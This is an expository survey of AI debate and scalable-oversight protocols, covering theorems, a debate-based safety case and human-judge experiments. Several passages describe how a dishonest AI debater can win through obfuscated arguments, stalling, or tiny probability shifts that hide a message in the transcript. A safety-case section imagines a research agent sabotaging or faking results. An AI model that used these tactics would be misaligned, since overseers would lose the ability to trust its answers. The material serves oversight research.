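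Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that an input of a million bits needs only around 20 queries, which is roughly the theoretical minimum. The *n*² calculation would need 43, but the difference hardly matters in practice. It would be very hard to prove that large budgets are ever necessary for problems whose answers are easy to check. A proof that one of these problems needs at least log₂(*n*) + 6 queries would show that it requires circuits of at least 8*n* gates, and the best such bound they could cite was about 5*n*.

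These figures exclude the defender's million-bit transcript and the debaters' unlimited computation. A bit is also a small unit. One step of a safety argument might take an engineer an afternoon to check, whereas a logic gate is trivial to check.

The theorem also assumes that the judge never makes a mistake, which matters more here than under random checking because the verdict depends on one check. A judge who misjudges one step in a thousand would misjudge about a thousand steps in a correct computation of a million. A dishonest challenger who can predict one of these mistakes can win by challenging that step.

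### Limiting the debaters' work

If a proof assumes that debaters have unlimited computing power, it may require work that an honest system cannot do in practice. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) therefore requires the honest debater to win with a polynomial amount of computing, even against an opponent with no limit. The debate is "doubly efficient" because the judge's work is small and the honest debater's work is manageable.

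The motivating example is an AI system that drafts legal contracts. Every passage must be right, since misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars, but paying an expert to read a whole contract for each training example would be far too expensive. With cross-examination, the expert rules only on the passage that the challenger disputes. An honest debater needs to run a computation of *T* steps only once, which takes time roughly proportional to *T* log *T*. The number of oracle queries the judge makes does not depend on *T*.

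This version assumes that everyone would give the same answer to the same question. In a second version, answers vary from person to person. At each step that calls for judgment, the defender states the probability that a person would say yes. The two debaters jointly generate a random number, which neither can rig, and use it to draw an answer with that probability. The challenger then either accepts the step or aborts, which ends the debate. After an abort, the judge collects human answers to that one question. If the share of yes answers is close enough to the defender's stated probability, the defender wins. Otherwise, the challenger wins.

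Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. The defender leaves out one study and estimates a 3/4 probability that a person would find a clear flaw in the study's methods. The challenger aborts, and the question goes to human raters. The defender wins if about three quarters of them find such a flaw.

Small errors can add up over a long computation, so the number of human answers needed depends on how sensitive the conclusion is to them. Let *K* bound this sensitivity, so that if no judgment's probability shifts by more than one percentage point, the probability of the final answer shifts by less than *K* points. The protocol sets *d* = 150*K*, rounded up, and has the judge collect 192*d*² ln 100 answers. For *K* = 1, that is about 20 million human answers to a single question. For a given *K*, the number is the same for a thousand steps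 as for a trillion. The constants were presumably chosen to suit the proof, and a working system would have to use far smaller ones. If *K* grows as fast as the square root of *T*, the savings disappear.

The guarantee is also weaker than in the fixed version. The honest side wins at least 60% of the time, although repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict can raise that figure.

Both versions rely on debaters who can predict human judgments accurately, and both cover only computations that a person could, in principle, check from start to finish. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) accordingly describes doubly-efficient debate as solving "a more limited class of problems" than the 2018 protocol. An honest challenger can always find the error in such a computation by rerunning it. The proofs depend on this, so they don't cover obfuscated arguments, whose flaws neither debater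 can find with the effort available. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when the judge is consistently wrong about certain questions.

### Errors too small to challenge

A challenger who can abort only once, and loses if the abort is unjustified, has to decide which errors are worth aborting over. In the version with varying answers, the challenger and the judge both estimate probabilities from samples, so both estimates are slightly off. An honest challenger therefore aborts only when the defender's figure differs from its own estimate by at least 1/(2*d*). The judge's threshold for ruling against the defender is half that, 1/(4*d*).

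*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* analyses what a defender can do in the remaining gap. A defender who shifts every reported probability by less than 1/(16*d*) is very unlikely to trigger an abort, and has almost the same chance of winning as one who reports honestly. For *d* = 150, this limit is about 0.04 percentage points.

Shifts this small hardly affect the verdict, but they can carry a hidden message. In one example, the debate is about whether a bridge is unsafe, and the defender correctly says that it is. The defender also secretly aims to suggest that neglected maintenance caused the damage, so it tilts its evidence that way. The information in the transcript about the cause grows at least in proportion to the number of rounds times the square of the shift, until there is nothing left to reveal. A longer debate therefore gives the defender more room to convey its hidden message,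 although elsewhere it gives the challenger more opportunities.

The proposed remedy is a second kind of challenge, in which the challenger claims that the defender's figures have drifted in one direction over the last *W* rounds. The judge then checks all of those rounds together. Because random errors tend to cancel out over many rounds and a persistent bias does not, this check can detect a shift as small as 1/(*d*√*W*). With it, a defender with such a bias wins at most 1 time in 150, while an honest defender with a true claim still wins at least 60% of the time.

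The extra work falls on the judge, who must collect human answers for every round in the window. Detecting a shift of 1/(16*d*) takes a window of 256 rounds, which by the protocol's formulas requires about 560 times as many answers as an ordinary challenge. Detecting a shift half as large takes a window four times as long, but the debaters' sampling work in each round stays the same.

### When the rounds run out

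In cross-examination the challenger goes straight to the error. In many debates, though, the debaters build a case one piece at a time, and the judge may run out of patience before it is complete. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, study this with a model called feature debate. Each debater gives an answer, then reveals one true fact about the world, called a feature, in each round. After *N* rounds the judge forms a final belief by Bayes' rule, and the debater whose answer is closer to that belief wins. Kovařík and Carey leave out lies, reasoning that the opponent could point them out and the judge could check.

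If the answer depends on at most *N* features, *N* rounds are enough, because either debater can reveal all the features without help. If it depends on one more feature, the debate can fail completely.

Suppose a bridge can safely reopen only if five conditions hold, and all five do. The judge thinks each condition has an independent 50% chance of holding. The debate lasts three rounds. The honest debater establishes one condition per round, while the opponent says the bridge is unsafe and spends its turns on irrelevant facts, such as the colour of the railings. At the end, two conditions have not been established, so the judge puts the probability that the bridge is safe at ½ × ½, or 25%. Because this is below 50%, the dishonest debater wins. The table shows the judge's belief after each round, and what happens if the judge starts out more trusting.

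| Rounds completed | Belief that the bridge is safe, if each condition starts at 50% | Belief that the bridge is safe, if each condition starts at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 59% |
| 1 | 6% | 66% |
| 2 | 13% | 73% |
| 3 | 25% | 81% |
| 4 | 50% | 90% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% |

With three rounds, the winner depends on the judge's first impression. The trusting judge sides with the honest debater throughout, but the sceptical judge would need five rounds to side with the honest debater. The limit also affects the two debaters unequally, because if one condition had failed, the opponent could have proved the failure in a single turn.

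A dishonest debater can make matters worse by stalling. Suppose there are only three conditions, so three rounds are just enough to prove them. The dishonest debater reveals that the inspector's licence had expired, which sounds fatal, and the judge's belief drops to almost nothing. The honest debater has to spend a turn showing that the inspector had renewed it in time. That leaves one condition unproved at the end, so the sceptical judge finishes at 50%. Two such objections leave the judge at 25%. In a harsher version, each objection takes several rounds to answer. The honest debater cannot answer an objection made in the last turn.

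Kovařík and Carey suggest a simple test for such problems, which is to repeat the debate with the speaking order reversed. If the result changes a lot, the debate is probably not tracking the truth. But the test can miss serious failures, as in the example with five conditions, where the judge ends at 25% whoever speaks first.

Round limits do less damage when evidence accumulates gradually. Suppose one side has four independent arguments that each multiply the odds in its favour by 4, and the other side has a single argument that multiplies the odds against by 8. From even odds, the judge's belief in the first side's answer is 33% after one round, 67% after two and 89% after three, compared with 97% once everything is revealed. A very short debate favours whichever side has the best single argument, but a moderate number of rounds comes close to the right answer. At the opposite extreme,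 if the question is whether an odd number of the five conditions hold, a judge who starts at 50% on each learns nothing about the answer until all five have been revealed. Experiments are needed to measure how much extra rounds help real judges.

The judge in this model is naive in an important way, treating each fact as if nobody had selected it. A shrewder judge would ask why the opponent spent three turns on railings when naming one failed condition would have won the debate, and would conclude that probably no condition had failed.

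Kovařík and Carey think that debates would work better if the rules let debaters make high-level claims and then required them to stand by those claims. The honest debater could say at the start that all five conditions hold, and the opponent would have to name one that doesn't. The judge could then settle the question with one check instead of five rounds of revealed facts.

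## Proofs about debates in which nobody can find the error

A challenger can name the false condition only if it knows which one is false, and many arguments are too large for it to rerun every step. A debater may then know that a conclusion is false without being able to say where the argument goes wrong. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update* (2020).

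### How obfuscated arguments arose

Barnes and Christiano ran debates with human debaters and a human judge, on physics questions too hard for the judge. Whenever dishonest debaters found a way to win, the researchers changed the rules. For example, some dishonest debaters used vague words and settled on a convenient meaning later. A new rule let the opponent ask a teammate of the debater clarifying questions. The teammate had seen only the earlier part of the debate.

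One tactic still worked after all the changes. The dishonest debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if their answer is right, and about 50% likely to be true if their answer is wrong. They argue that the subclaim is true and that it implies their answer, then defend each of these claims in the same way. After many repetitions, they are either defending something true or have collected enough false assumptions to support almost anything. They never need to know which assumptions are false, so questioning the debater doesn't reveal the flaw.

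Formal logic provides a simple example. Suppose *F* is false and the dishonest debater wants to prove it. They choose a statement *A* that nobody can easily settle, and claim both "*A*" and "if *A*, then *F*". Exactly one of these claims is false, the second if *A* is true and the first if *A* is false. The debater can then use a new statement *B* to split "*A*" into "if *B*, then *A*" and "if that conditional holds, then *A*". Both parts are true if *A* is true, and exactly one is false if *A* is false. Any other statement can be split the same way. After ten rounds of splitting every statement, there are 1,024 statements, exactly one of them false, and after twenty there are more than a million.

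Barnes and Christiano report that they could build arguments of this kind for all the physics questions they were studying, including problems about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. In one argument, "yes" answers to two subquestions were supposed to show that the correct answer was "It speeds up", and each of those answers rested on further subquestions. There seemed to be no easier way to find the flaw than to go through every subquestion, because it was unclear at the early branches which half contained the mistake. A reader of the post remarked that the honest debater in the ball problem ended up doubting every part equally, like someone who knew only that the conclusion was false.

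The researchers did not systematically test whether other experts could find the flaws. The debates therefore show that skilled people can build such arguments, but not how often the arguments would defeat a new opponent.

### Why "some step is probably wrong" is not enough

An honest debater facing an obfuscated argument can truthfully say that some step is probably wrong, but a dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument for a true conclusion.

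Suppose a true conclusion depends on 100 steps, all of them correct. The dishonest debater concedes that each step is 97% likely to be right. If the steps are independent, the conclusion is less than 5% likely to be right. Finding one step correct barely helps the judge, because both debaters expected that result. Even if each step really had a 3% chance of being wrong, 99 checks would find no errors about 5% of the time, so the judge has to check nearly the whole argument to dismiss the objection.

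The honest arguments in the physics debates had this problem too. Barnes and Christiano already had about 30 subquestions after expanding less than half of each argument. The largest disagreement they found at the end of a branch was between probabilities of about 100% and 96%, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater. A judge who ignores vague objections will accept obfuscated arguments, but accepting such objections would mean rejecting long true arguments.

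An honest debater might instead try to show that the opponent's argument is suspicious as a whole. This works in some cases. For example, a fast test can show that a number several hundred digits long is composite without revealing its factors. If a dishonest debater claims that the number has no factor below some point and none above it, the honest debater cannot say which claim is false, but they can explain that factors are hard to find, so failing to find one means little. In physics, a debater's only reason for suspicion may be a sense, built up over many problems, that the opponent's approach gets messy. Debate conveys such knowledge poorly because there may be no chain of small steps behind it.

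Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if searching it at random would probably find a flaw if its conclusion were wrong. Such an argument is either small or robust enough that its conclusion is right unless many steps are wrong. They doubted that arguments of these two kinds could justify many important decisions. In later proofs, researchers have mostly tried to work out exactly how robust an argument has to be.

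### Prover-estimator debate

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, one debater, the prover, breaks a claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, gives a probability for each subclaim instead of looking for the false one. The prover then picks a subclaim whose probability it thinks is wrong, says whether the estimate is too high or too low, and breaks that subclaim down in the next round. After the last round, a human judges the remaining subclaim.

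Suppose an obfuscated argument has ten subclaims, all of which must be true for the conclusion to hold. Both debaters know that exactly one is false, but neither knows which. The estimator gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true and adds that exactly one is false, which implies that the conclusion is false. If the prover says that 90% is too low for one subclaim, and the judge settles that subclaim immediately, the prover gains 0.1 when it is true, which happens nine times in ten, and loses 0.9 when it is false. The prover gains nothing on average, so the estimator can now respond well to an obfuscated argument by stating its uncertainty honestly.

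The earlier rounds have no human verdict, so the score compares the estimator's probability for a claim with the probability implied by its estimates for the subclaims. The prover gains points if it correctly predicted the direction of the mismatch, and the possible gains grow from round to round. A dishonest estimator can keep its estimates consistent for a while and make an honest prover lose some points. But it must eventually contradict itself or disagree with the human judge, and the prover then wins back more than it lost.

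An honest prover can still lose if its argument is too delicate. Suppose a conclusion needs 100 subclaims, all of them true. A dishonest estimator can say that exactly one is false and that each is 99% likely to be true. It then gives the conclusion a probability of 0% when the correct figure is 100%, but its figure for each subclaim is only one percentage point off, so the prover has very little to gain by challenging any of them.

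The protocol therefore relies on a stability condition. Suppose that someone changes the correct answers to the subclaims at random, so that each answer has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong. The changes may be coordinated. The step is ρ-stable if, for every *ε*,

probability that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ*ε*.

A conclusion that needs all 100 subclaims has ρ = 100, because giving each subclaim a 1% chance of being the single false one is enough to overturn it every time. The conclusion that most studies support a drug has ρ of about 4 if two thirds of them do. The definition originally used a different kind of probability, which left an error in the main theorem. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and the corrected version dates from July 2026.

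If the debate has *d* levels, an honest prover with a stable argument can expect a payoff of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on nearly every question. For any prover strategy, there is an estimator that keeps the prover's average payoff to at most

(share of questions answered correctly) / ρᵈ⁺¹ + *η*,

where *η* is an error that the estimator can reduce by doing more computation. With ρ = 4 and *d* = 3, the honest payoff is at least 1/256. A prover that is wrong about a tenth of the questions averages at most nine tenths of that, plus *η*. The difference is only about 0.0004, so *η* must be very small for honesty to pay.

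This guarantee covers the average over many questions, so a prover can do well overall and still answer a few wrong. The bound on the estimator's work contains the factor 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims per step. For ten subclaims, this factor is about a billion. The proof also needs the true answers to construct the estimator, so it shows that a good estimator exists but not how to train one.

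Stability matters more for usefulness than for safety. If a dishonest prover gives an unstable argument, the estimator can keep the prover's average payoff low. But an honest prover whose only arguments are unstable will also do badly.

### Living with some errors

A developer might accept a few wrong answers if no small number of them could do much damage. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines a safety case for this situation. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Here the system is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by faking results.

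The argument has four parts. First, training has taught the agent to play the debate game nearly as well as possible. Second, an agent that plays this well gives wrong answers at most a small fraction of the time. Third, continued training during use keeps that fraction below *ε*. Fourth, the agent cannot cause serious harm with so few errors. The second part needs a proof about the protocol, and Buhl and colleagues had prover-estimator debate in mind for it.

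The company supports the last part by running the agent in a sealed datacentre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, taking out one research paper and then resetting everything. Buhl and colleagues assume that successful sabotage takes at least *Z* bad actions and treat every error as if a hostile agent had chosen it.

Suppose a run has 1,000 actions, *ε* is 1% and *Z* is 50. An average run then has at most ten errors. If errors are independent, a run will practically never reach 50. But errors could cluster, with the agent making 50 in one run out of five and none in the others. The sketch therefore adds other protections. Debates judge the agent's individual actions as well as its paper, and a separately trained checker debates the finished paper several times. The company uses the paper only if it passes every time.

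Buhl and colleagues say the argument is not strong with current techniques. They know of no reliable way to show that a model isn't holding back winning arguments during training, and they expect getting accurate human judgments to be among the hardest parts. The argument also fails where a single bad action could be disastrous, because retraining would come too late.

### Sampling the subclaims that matter

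*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* sets out a simpler protocol by Jonah Brown-Cohen and the three researchers who corrected the theorem. It has a stronger guarantee: the honest side does well on every individual question, whatever strategy the other side uses. The rules fix in advance the number of levels *d*, a simple method for combining answers to subclaims, and a limit on how sensitive any step may be.

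1. The defender answers the main question.
2. The defender breaks the current claim into subclaims and says whether each is true or false. If these answers, once combined, do not give the answer it has already committed to, it loses.
3. The challenger calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in the defender's answers. If the result is above the limit, the defender loses.
4. Otherwise, the challenger draws one subclaim at random, using probabilities that come from the same calculation. The debate returns to step 2 with that subclaim as the current claim.
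5. After *d* levels, the judge checks the one claim that remains. The defender wins if its answer to that claim is right.

The measure of sensitivity is fractional block sensitivity, written ρ, which also appears in the stability condition. Call a set of subclaims sensitive if being wrong about exactly those subclaims would make the defender wrong about the conclusion. The challenger gives each subclaim *i* a nonnegative weight *t*ᵢ, choosing the smallest total weight for which the weights in every sensitive set add up to at least 1. This total is ρ. The challenger then draws subclaim *i* with probability *t*ᵢ/ρ, so the chance of drawing from any given sensitive set is at least 1/ρ.

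This is a linear program, which maximizes or minimizes a weighted sum under linear constraints. The paper defines ρ using the deceiver's version of the program, and the challenger's version is its dual. The deceiver gives each sensitive set *B* a weight *w*_B, making the total as large as possible while the weights of the sets containing any one subclaim add up to at most 1. The largest possible total is ρ. If the deceiver then picks a set with probability *w*_B/ρ and lies about exactly the subclaims in it, each subclaim is false with probability at most 1/ρ. The two programs have the same optimum, so the challenger cannot guarantee a better chance than 1/ρ of drawing a lie in one step.

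For example, suppose a bridge is safe if its strain gauges are properly calibrated and at least five of nine girder readings are acceptable. The defender claims that the gauges are properly calibrated and that each of the nine readings is acceptable. The conclusion is overturned only if the calibration claim is false or at least five of the reading claims are false. The best weights are 1 for the calibration claim and 1/5 for each reading, so ρ is 2.8. The challenger should draw the calibration claim 36% of the time and each reading 7% of the time. Drawing all ten claims equally often would catch a false calibration claim only 10% of the time.

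### The chance of catching a lie

A defender who gives the wrong answer to the main question loses each run of this protocol with probability at least ρ⁻ᵈ, where ρ is now the limit set by the rules. The proof follows the error down the claim tree.

Suppose the defender is wrong about the current claim and has passed both tests. Let *B* be the set of subclaims it has answered wrongly. Correct answers to all the subclaims would combine to give the correct answer to the claim, so correcting the answers in *B* would change the conclusion. *B* is therefore sensitive, and its weights add up to at least 1. All the weights together add up to at most ρ, so the challenger draws a subclaim from *B* with probability at least 1/ρ.

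The defender is then also wrong about the new current claim, and the same reasoning applies at the next level. After *d* levels, with probability at least (1/ρ)ᵈ, the defender either has already lost by failing a test or is still committed to a false claim, which the judge's check exposes. The challenger only has to understand how the conclusion depends on the subclaims, and never needs to know which of them are false.

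ρ depends heavily on how the subclaims combine. Suppose each claim has 99 subclaims and is true if most of them are. The defender says that 66 are true. At least 17 of these must be false for the claim to be false, so the challenger can give each of the 66 a weight of 1/17. This makes ρ equal to 66/17, or about 3.9. If the claim instead needs all 99 subclaims to be true, a single false one makes it false, so every subclaim needs a weight of 1 and ρ is 99. In the table, the same pattern repeats at each of three levels, which gives a claim tree with 970,299 leaves (the claims at the bottom that the judge can check).

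| How each claim depends on its 99 subclaims | ρ | ρ³ | Runs for a 95% chance of catching a lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, 50 said to be true | 50 | 125,000 | about 374,000 |
| Majority, 55 said to be true | 9.2 | 770 | 2,306 |
| Majority, 66 said to be true | 3.9 | 59 | 174 |
| Majority, 80 said to be true | 2.6 | 17 | 50 |
| Majority, all 99 said to be true | 2.0 | 8 | 22 |
| All 99 must be true | 99 | 970,299 | about 2.9 million |

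If the rules allow any ρ up to 4, each run has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a lie, so 191 runs are enough for a 95% chance. The judge checks one claim per run, so at most 191 out of almost a million. When all the subclaims must be true, random draws take more checks than going through every leaf once.

The proof treats the judge's answers as correct by definition. If the judge wrongly rejected 1% of true claims, an honest defender would have only about a 15% chance of getting through 191 runs without a rejection. Counting failed runs instead of rejecting the defender after the first failure would help only a little. A liar's lies might cause it to fail as few as 1.6% of runs, which is hard to distinguish from a 1% error rate without many more runs.

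### Who must search

The paper also proves that no protocol can do much better if it can learn about human judgment only by asking questions. Suppose ρ is at least some fixed value at every step of the claim tree. A checker that is right with probability at least 1 − *δ*, whether the conclusion is true or false, must make at least (1 − 2*δ*)ρᵈ oracle queries. For 95% reliability with ρ = 4 and three levels, the minimum is 58 queries. When all 99 subclaims must be true, it is more than 873,000.

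When the tree has one level and the conclusion needs all its subclaims, a checker that makes few queries must leave some subclaim almost unexamined. If only that subclaim were false, the conclusion would be false, but the checker would usually get exactly the same answers as when every subclaim is true. The general proof uses the deceiver's linear program to find a sensitive set that the checker rarely queries, then repeats the argument down the tree.

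The lower bound counts the queries of the judge and an honest challenger together, as if they were one checker. It is therefore consistent with cross-examination, in which the judge can settle a dispute about a million-step computation by reading a couple of dozen bits, because that figure leaves out the challenger's searching. Similarly, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* notes in a footnote that doubly-efficient debate would reduce the judge's work on its claim trees to a single query, but the running time would still grow in proportion to the number of leaves.

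In the example with 99 subclaims and three levels, a challenger in cross-examination may have to search 970,299 leaves to find one error to show the judge. With ρ limited to 4, it can make 191 random draws instead. If it can predict the judge's answers, it could check those 191 leaves itself and send the judge only a false one. The judge's budget can therefore be tiny in either case, and low sensitivity mainly reduces the budget the challenger needs.

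Two ways around the lower bound remain open. A challenger who could solve the original problem might use that ability to narrow the search, although obfuscated arguments are designed to make it useless for finding the flaw. A protocol could also use knowledge of how human judgment works, beyond its answers to particular questions, although the classical methods for using such knowledge about ordinary computations seem unlikely to carry over to human judgment.

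### True conclusions that the rule excludes

Defenders lose automatically if their arguments are too sensitive to errors in human judgments, even if every word is true. The justification is that human judgments are fuzzy, so people should distrust a conclusion that depends on every one of them being right. This is reasonable for a claim like "most studies support this drug", where a result of 50 studies to 49 should not convince anyone, but some true conclusions are inherently sensitive.

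Mathematical proofs are the standard example of an argument that a single false step invalidates. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* suggests sending mathematical subclaims to a computer proof checker and using debate for the fuzzier ones. A contract in which every clause must be right has the same structure, but no proof checker can judge whether a clause says what the parties meant.

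Claims that nothing is wrong are also sensitive. If an AI system says that none of a bridge's 99 critical joints is cracked, ρ is 99, because a single cracked joint would make the claim false. If the system instead says that at least one joint is cracked and names it, ρ is 1, because the challenger only has to look at that joint. The rule therefore makes it easy to show that a bridge is dangerous and hard to show that it is safe. It is hard for the same reason to show that a program contains no backdoor or that a report contains no lies, and overseers often want this kind of assurance.

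An honest defender can sometimes avoid this problem by finding a less sensitive argument for the same conclusion. One such argument is enough, provided it stays within the limit and the defender can answer all its subclaims correctly. If the bridge can safely carry traffic with up to ten cracked joints, the defender can argue that at most ten are cracked. If the defender says all 99 joints are sound, 11 of them would have to be cracked to overturn the conclusion, so ρ falls from 99 to 9. This works because the bridge has spare strength, and rewording the argument wouldn't help if it had none.

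Excluding sensitive arguments can also distort training. Suppose the true answer has only sensitive arguments, while the false answer has one within the limit. The honest defender then loses every time. With a limit of 4 and three levels, a liar might go uncaught in 63 of 64 runs, so training on a single run per question would reward the lie. Many runs per question would catch most such lies, but the honest answer would still receive no reward, so the defender also needs the option of giving no answer.

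### Doing without the second debater

Robust arguments can make the challenger unnecessary. The single-prover protocols of Chen and colleagues rely on a computation whose output stays correct even if a fraction *ε* of the oracle's answers are wrong, which implies that ρ is at most about 1/*ε*.

In their most efficient protocol for such computations, the prover runs the computation and records every question to the oracle with its answer. It then sends the verifier a short cryptographic fingerprint of the record, which stops the prover from changing the record later. The prover also proves that the computation gives the claimed output if the recorded answers are right. The verifier then picks 2/*ε* entries at random and checks them with the oracle. If more than a fraction *ε* of the answers are wrong, all the checks pass at most 14% of the time, and repeating the protocol lowers that figure.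 If fewer are wrong, the output is still correct because the computation is robust. For *ε* = 5%, the verifier makes 40 queries per run, however long the computation is.

Chen and colleagues suggest that redundancy could make many tasks robust, for example by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer. They leave the formal version as an open problem, but the savings may be limited, as a simple case shows. Suppose that ten conditions must all hold, nine people judge each one, and all 90 answers are yes. The conclusion survives any four mistaken answers, so *ε* is about 4.4% and one run takes 45 queries. Asking one person about each condition takes only ten queries, so redundancy here protects against stray mistakes but doesn't reduce the number of queries needed.

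They also have a protocol that needs only one oracle query and no robustness, if a low-degree polynomial describes the oracle's answers. Two different low-degree polynomials agree at very few points, so a prover who uses a wrong one will almost certainly fail a test at a random point. An engineer can convert a database into this form. It is hard to see how to do the same for human judgment, because the random point will usually not correspond to any question a person could understand.

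*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) replaces the cryptography with rewinding, which overseers can do to an AI model but not to a person. The verifier saves a snapshot of the model after it has committed to its record, asks about one entry, restores the snapshot and asks about another. Restoring the snapshot erases the earlier question from the model's memory, so the model cannot adjust its answers to fit what the verifier has already seen. This works even against a prover with unlimited computing power, and the number of oracle queries is again roughly proportional to 1/*ε*.

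They measured the work required of the verifier and prover on a task with handwritten digits. The oracle was a six-pixel classifier of the kind Irving and colleagues had used as a judge. The computation determined whether most of a large number of random six-pixel views supported a particular digit. As the number of views rose from 256 to about 67 million, the verifier's median number of oracle queries stayed between 74 and 80. It hardly changed because about 30% of the answers would have to be wrong to overturn a typical result, whatever the number of views. At the largest size, the verifier took about an eighth as long as running the computation directly, and the prover took about 60 times as long.

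Majority votes over random views are close to an ideal case for this method, and Guan and colleagues used only images for which the vote was correct and reasonably robust. They describe the test as a proof of concept. Nobody yet knows how many real oversight tasks are this robust.

Rewinding also fails if the model can store information somewhere the verifier does not restore, such as an external file. An AI agent with access to files or the internet would therefore need a much more tightly sealed environment than a model that only answers questions.

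Both single-prover methods need a full description of the computation before they start, even if the verifier could never carry it out. In the debate protocol, the defender can choose how to break down the task as the debate proceeds, and the two sides only have to agree in advance on how to combine the answers. Debate is therefore better suited to tasks that nobody yet knows how to do. Chen and colleagues list such tasks as an open problem for their own approach.

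## Experiments with human judges

Human judges misread evidence and disagree with one another, unlike the idealised judges in the proofs. In the early experiments, from 2019 to 2023, people mostly took the roles of both the AI systems and the judges, because language models were still poor debaters.

### Ought's claim trees

Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) describes a first design, in which a judge had to decide which of two experts was honest about a music review. The judge could read at most 650 characters, which was never the whole review, and could ask up to six questions. Both experts answered each question, and a new judge under the same limits decided which answer was honest, asking more questions if necessary.

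Each judge had a small budget, but the total across judges could be large. If every judge asked all six questions, three levels of questions would require 258 judges besides the first. In one extreme case, 22 people worked on 42 subquestions for more than two months without reaching a verdict on the main question. Ought then had the two experts agree on a single branch to explore, much as in debate. At that point, Ought had not shown that the method worked reliably.

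In its next experiment, published in January 2020, Ought had the experts build the whole claim tree in advance. One expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that could be true or false, provided the expert was at least 90% sure of the answer. The same expert then built the best case for the claim, using quotations from the review as evidence. A second expert, who had also read the review, attached rebuttals, which had to be quotations too. Judges who had not read the review each saw one step and estimated how likely it was to hold. Ought collected at least four judgments on every step for 49 trees, 24 with true main claims and 25 with false ones.

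Two settings, a percentile and a threshold, turned these estimates into a verdict. The percentile picked one estimate from the range that the judges gave for a step (the 50th is the median, and the 1st is close to the lowest). The step passed if that estimate exceeded the threshold. Under the weakest-link rule, a tree passed only if all its steps did.

Ought chose the settings separately for each depth, after seeing the data. It looked for the settings with the highest recall (the share of true claims the method accepts) that kept precision (the share of accepted claims that are true) above 80%. The counts for depths 0 and 1 include two trees beyond the 49.

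| Depth | What the judges saw | Precision | Recall | True claims accepted | False claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The claim alone | 1.00 | 0.08 | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 |
| 1 | The claim, with quotations for and against | 0.82 | 0.36 | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 |
| 2 | One step of a tree with subclaims | 0.91 | 0.42 | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 |

The perfect precision at depth 0 means little, since the method accepted only two claims there. When judges had to guess from the claim alone, they judged 20 of 51 claims correctly. Quotations helped, but even at depth 2 the method rejected more than half of the true claims.

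Depths 1 and 2 differ by one true claim and one false claim, and Ought did not show that the extra layer made any difference. Depth 2 required 1,552 judgments, compared with 344 for depth 1. Some depth-2 judges could also read up to 600 characters instead of 400, so even a clear advantage for depth 2 might have come from the extra text.

The figures also depend heavily on the settings. At depth 2, the 1st percentile with a threshold of 29% gives a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.38, while the 25th percentile with a threshold of 50% gives a precision of 0.60 and a recall of 0.50. Judges disagreed widely about the same step, and they tended to believe what they read, even when it was false. This is probably why the best depth-2 settings came close to rejecting a tree whenever one judge strongly doubted one step.

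### What a rebuttal could contain

Ought then looked at why nine of the 25 false claims passed when using the 25th percentile and the 50% threshold. In eight of the nine trees, the judges overlooked that key evidence was missing, and in eight, individual steps were too complex (most trees had both problems). Badly chosen rebuttals contributed to only two. The rebutting experts had usually done what they could, but the rules only allowed them to quote about 200 characters, without adding any words of their own.

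Sometimes the limit on quotation length was too tight. One false claim was that a film "features a group of high-school activists". In the supporting quotations, the reviewer called the activists "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats". The reviewer meant immature adults, one of them a college graduate, but the clues to their age were scattered through the review. In some such trees, a 300-character quotation would have been enough. In others, the necessary context was spread over a review of perhaps 5,000 characters.

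Another claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims, that the reviewer emphasised the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading, seemed to support this, but it was the film's artistic treatment of history that excited the reviewer. The rebutting expert could see the gap between the subclaims and the conclusion, but no sentence in the review stated it. A dozen words of explanation might have been enough to point it out, whereas with an unlimited quotation allowance the expert could have quoted the entire review and still left the judge to notice the gap.

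The form of a rebuttal can therefore matter as much as its length. But an expert who can use free text to explain a real gap can also use it to invent one. Ought proposed, but had not tested, letting experts make new claims in their rebuttals, supported by quotations and open to further rebuttal. This would add to the judges' work.

The quotation rule also counted against true claims. Under the same settings, the method rejected twelve of them, six partly because the evidence was indirect. One reviewer showed approval of a film by describing its heroine's bad week, including a stranger in a bar who spoils the plot of her book. The paragraph as a whole is favourable, but no single sentence gives much evidence of the film's quality. Mistakes by the experts who built the trees contributed to eight of the twelve rejections.

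### Debates about short stories

Another group of experiments used QuALITY, a set of hard multiple-choice questions about long texts, mostly science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired writers to argue for a right or a wrong answer in at most 500 characters, with one to three supporting extracts of up to 250 characters each. Judges had 90 seconds to look at the story and any of this material they were given. They did worst with the story alone and best with the story and the extracts, and adding the arguments brought no clear benefit.

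Parrish and colleagues suspected that the arguments failed because neither side answered the other. Lack of time is not an obvious explanation, since judges who saw the arguments typically finished in 57 seconds, and limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds gave almost the same accuracy in a pilot.

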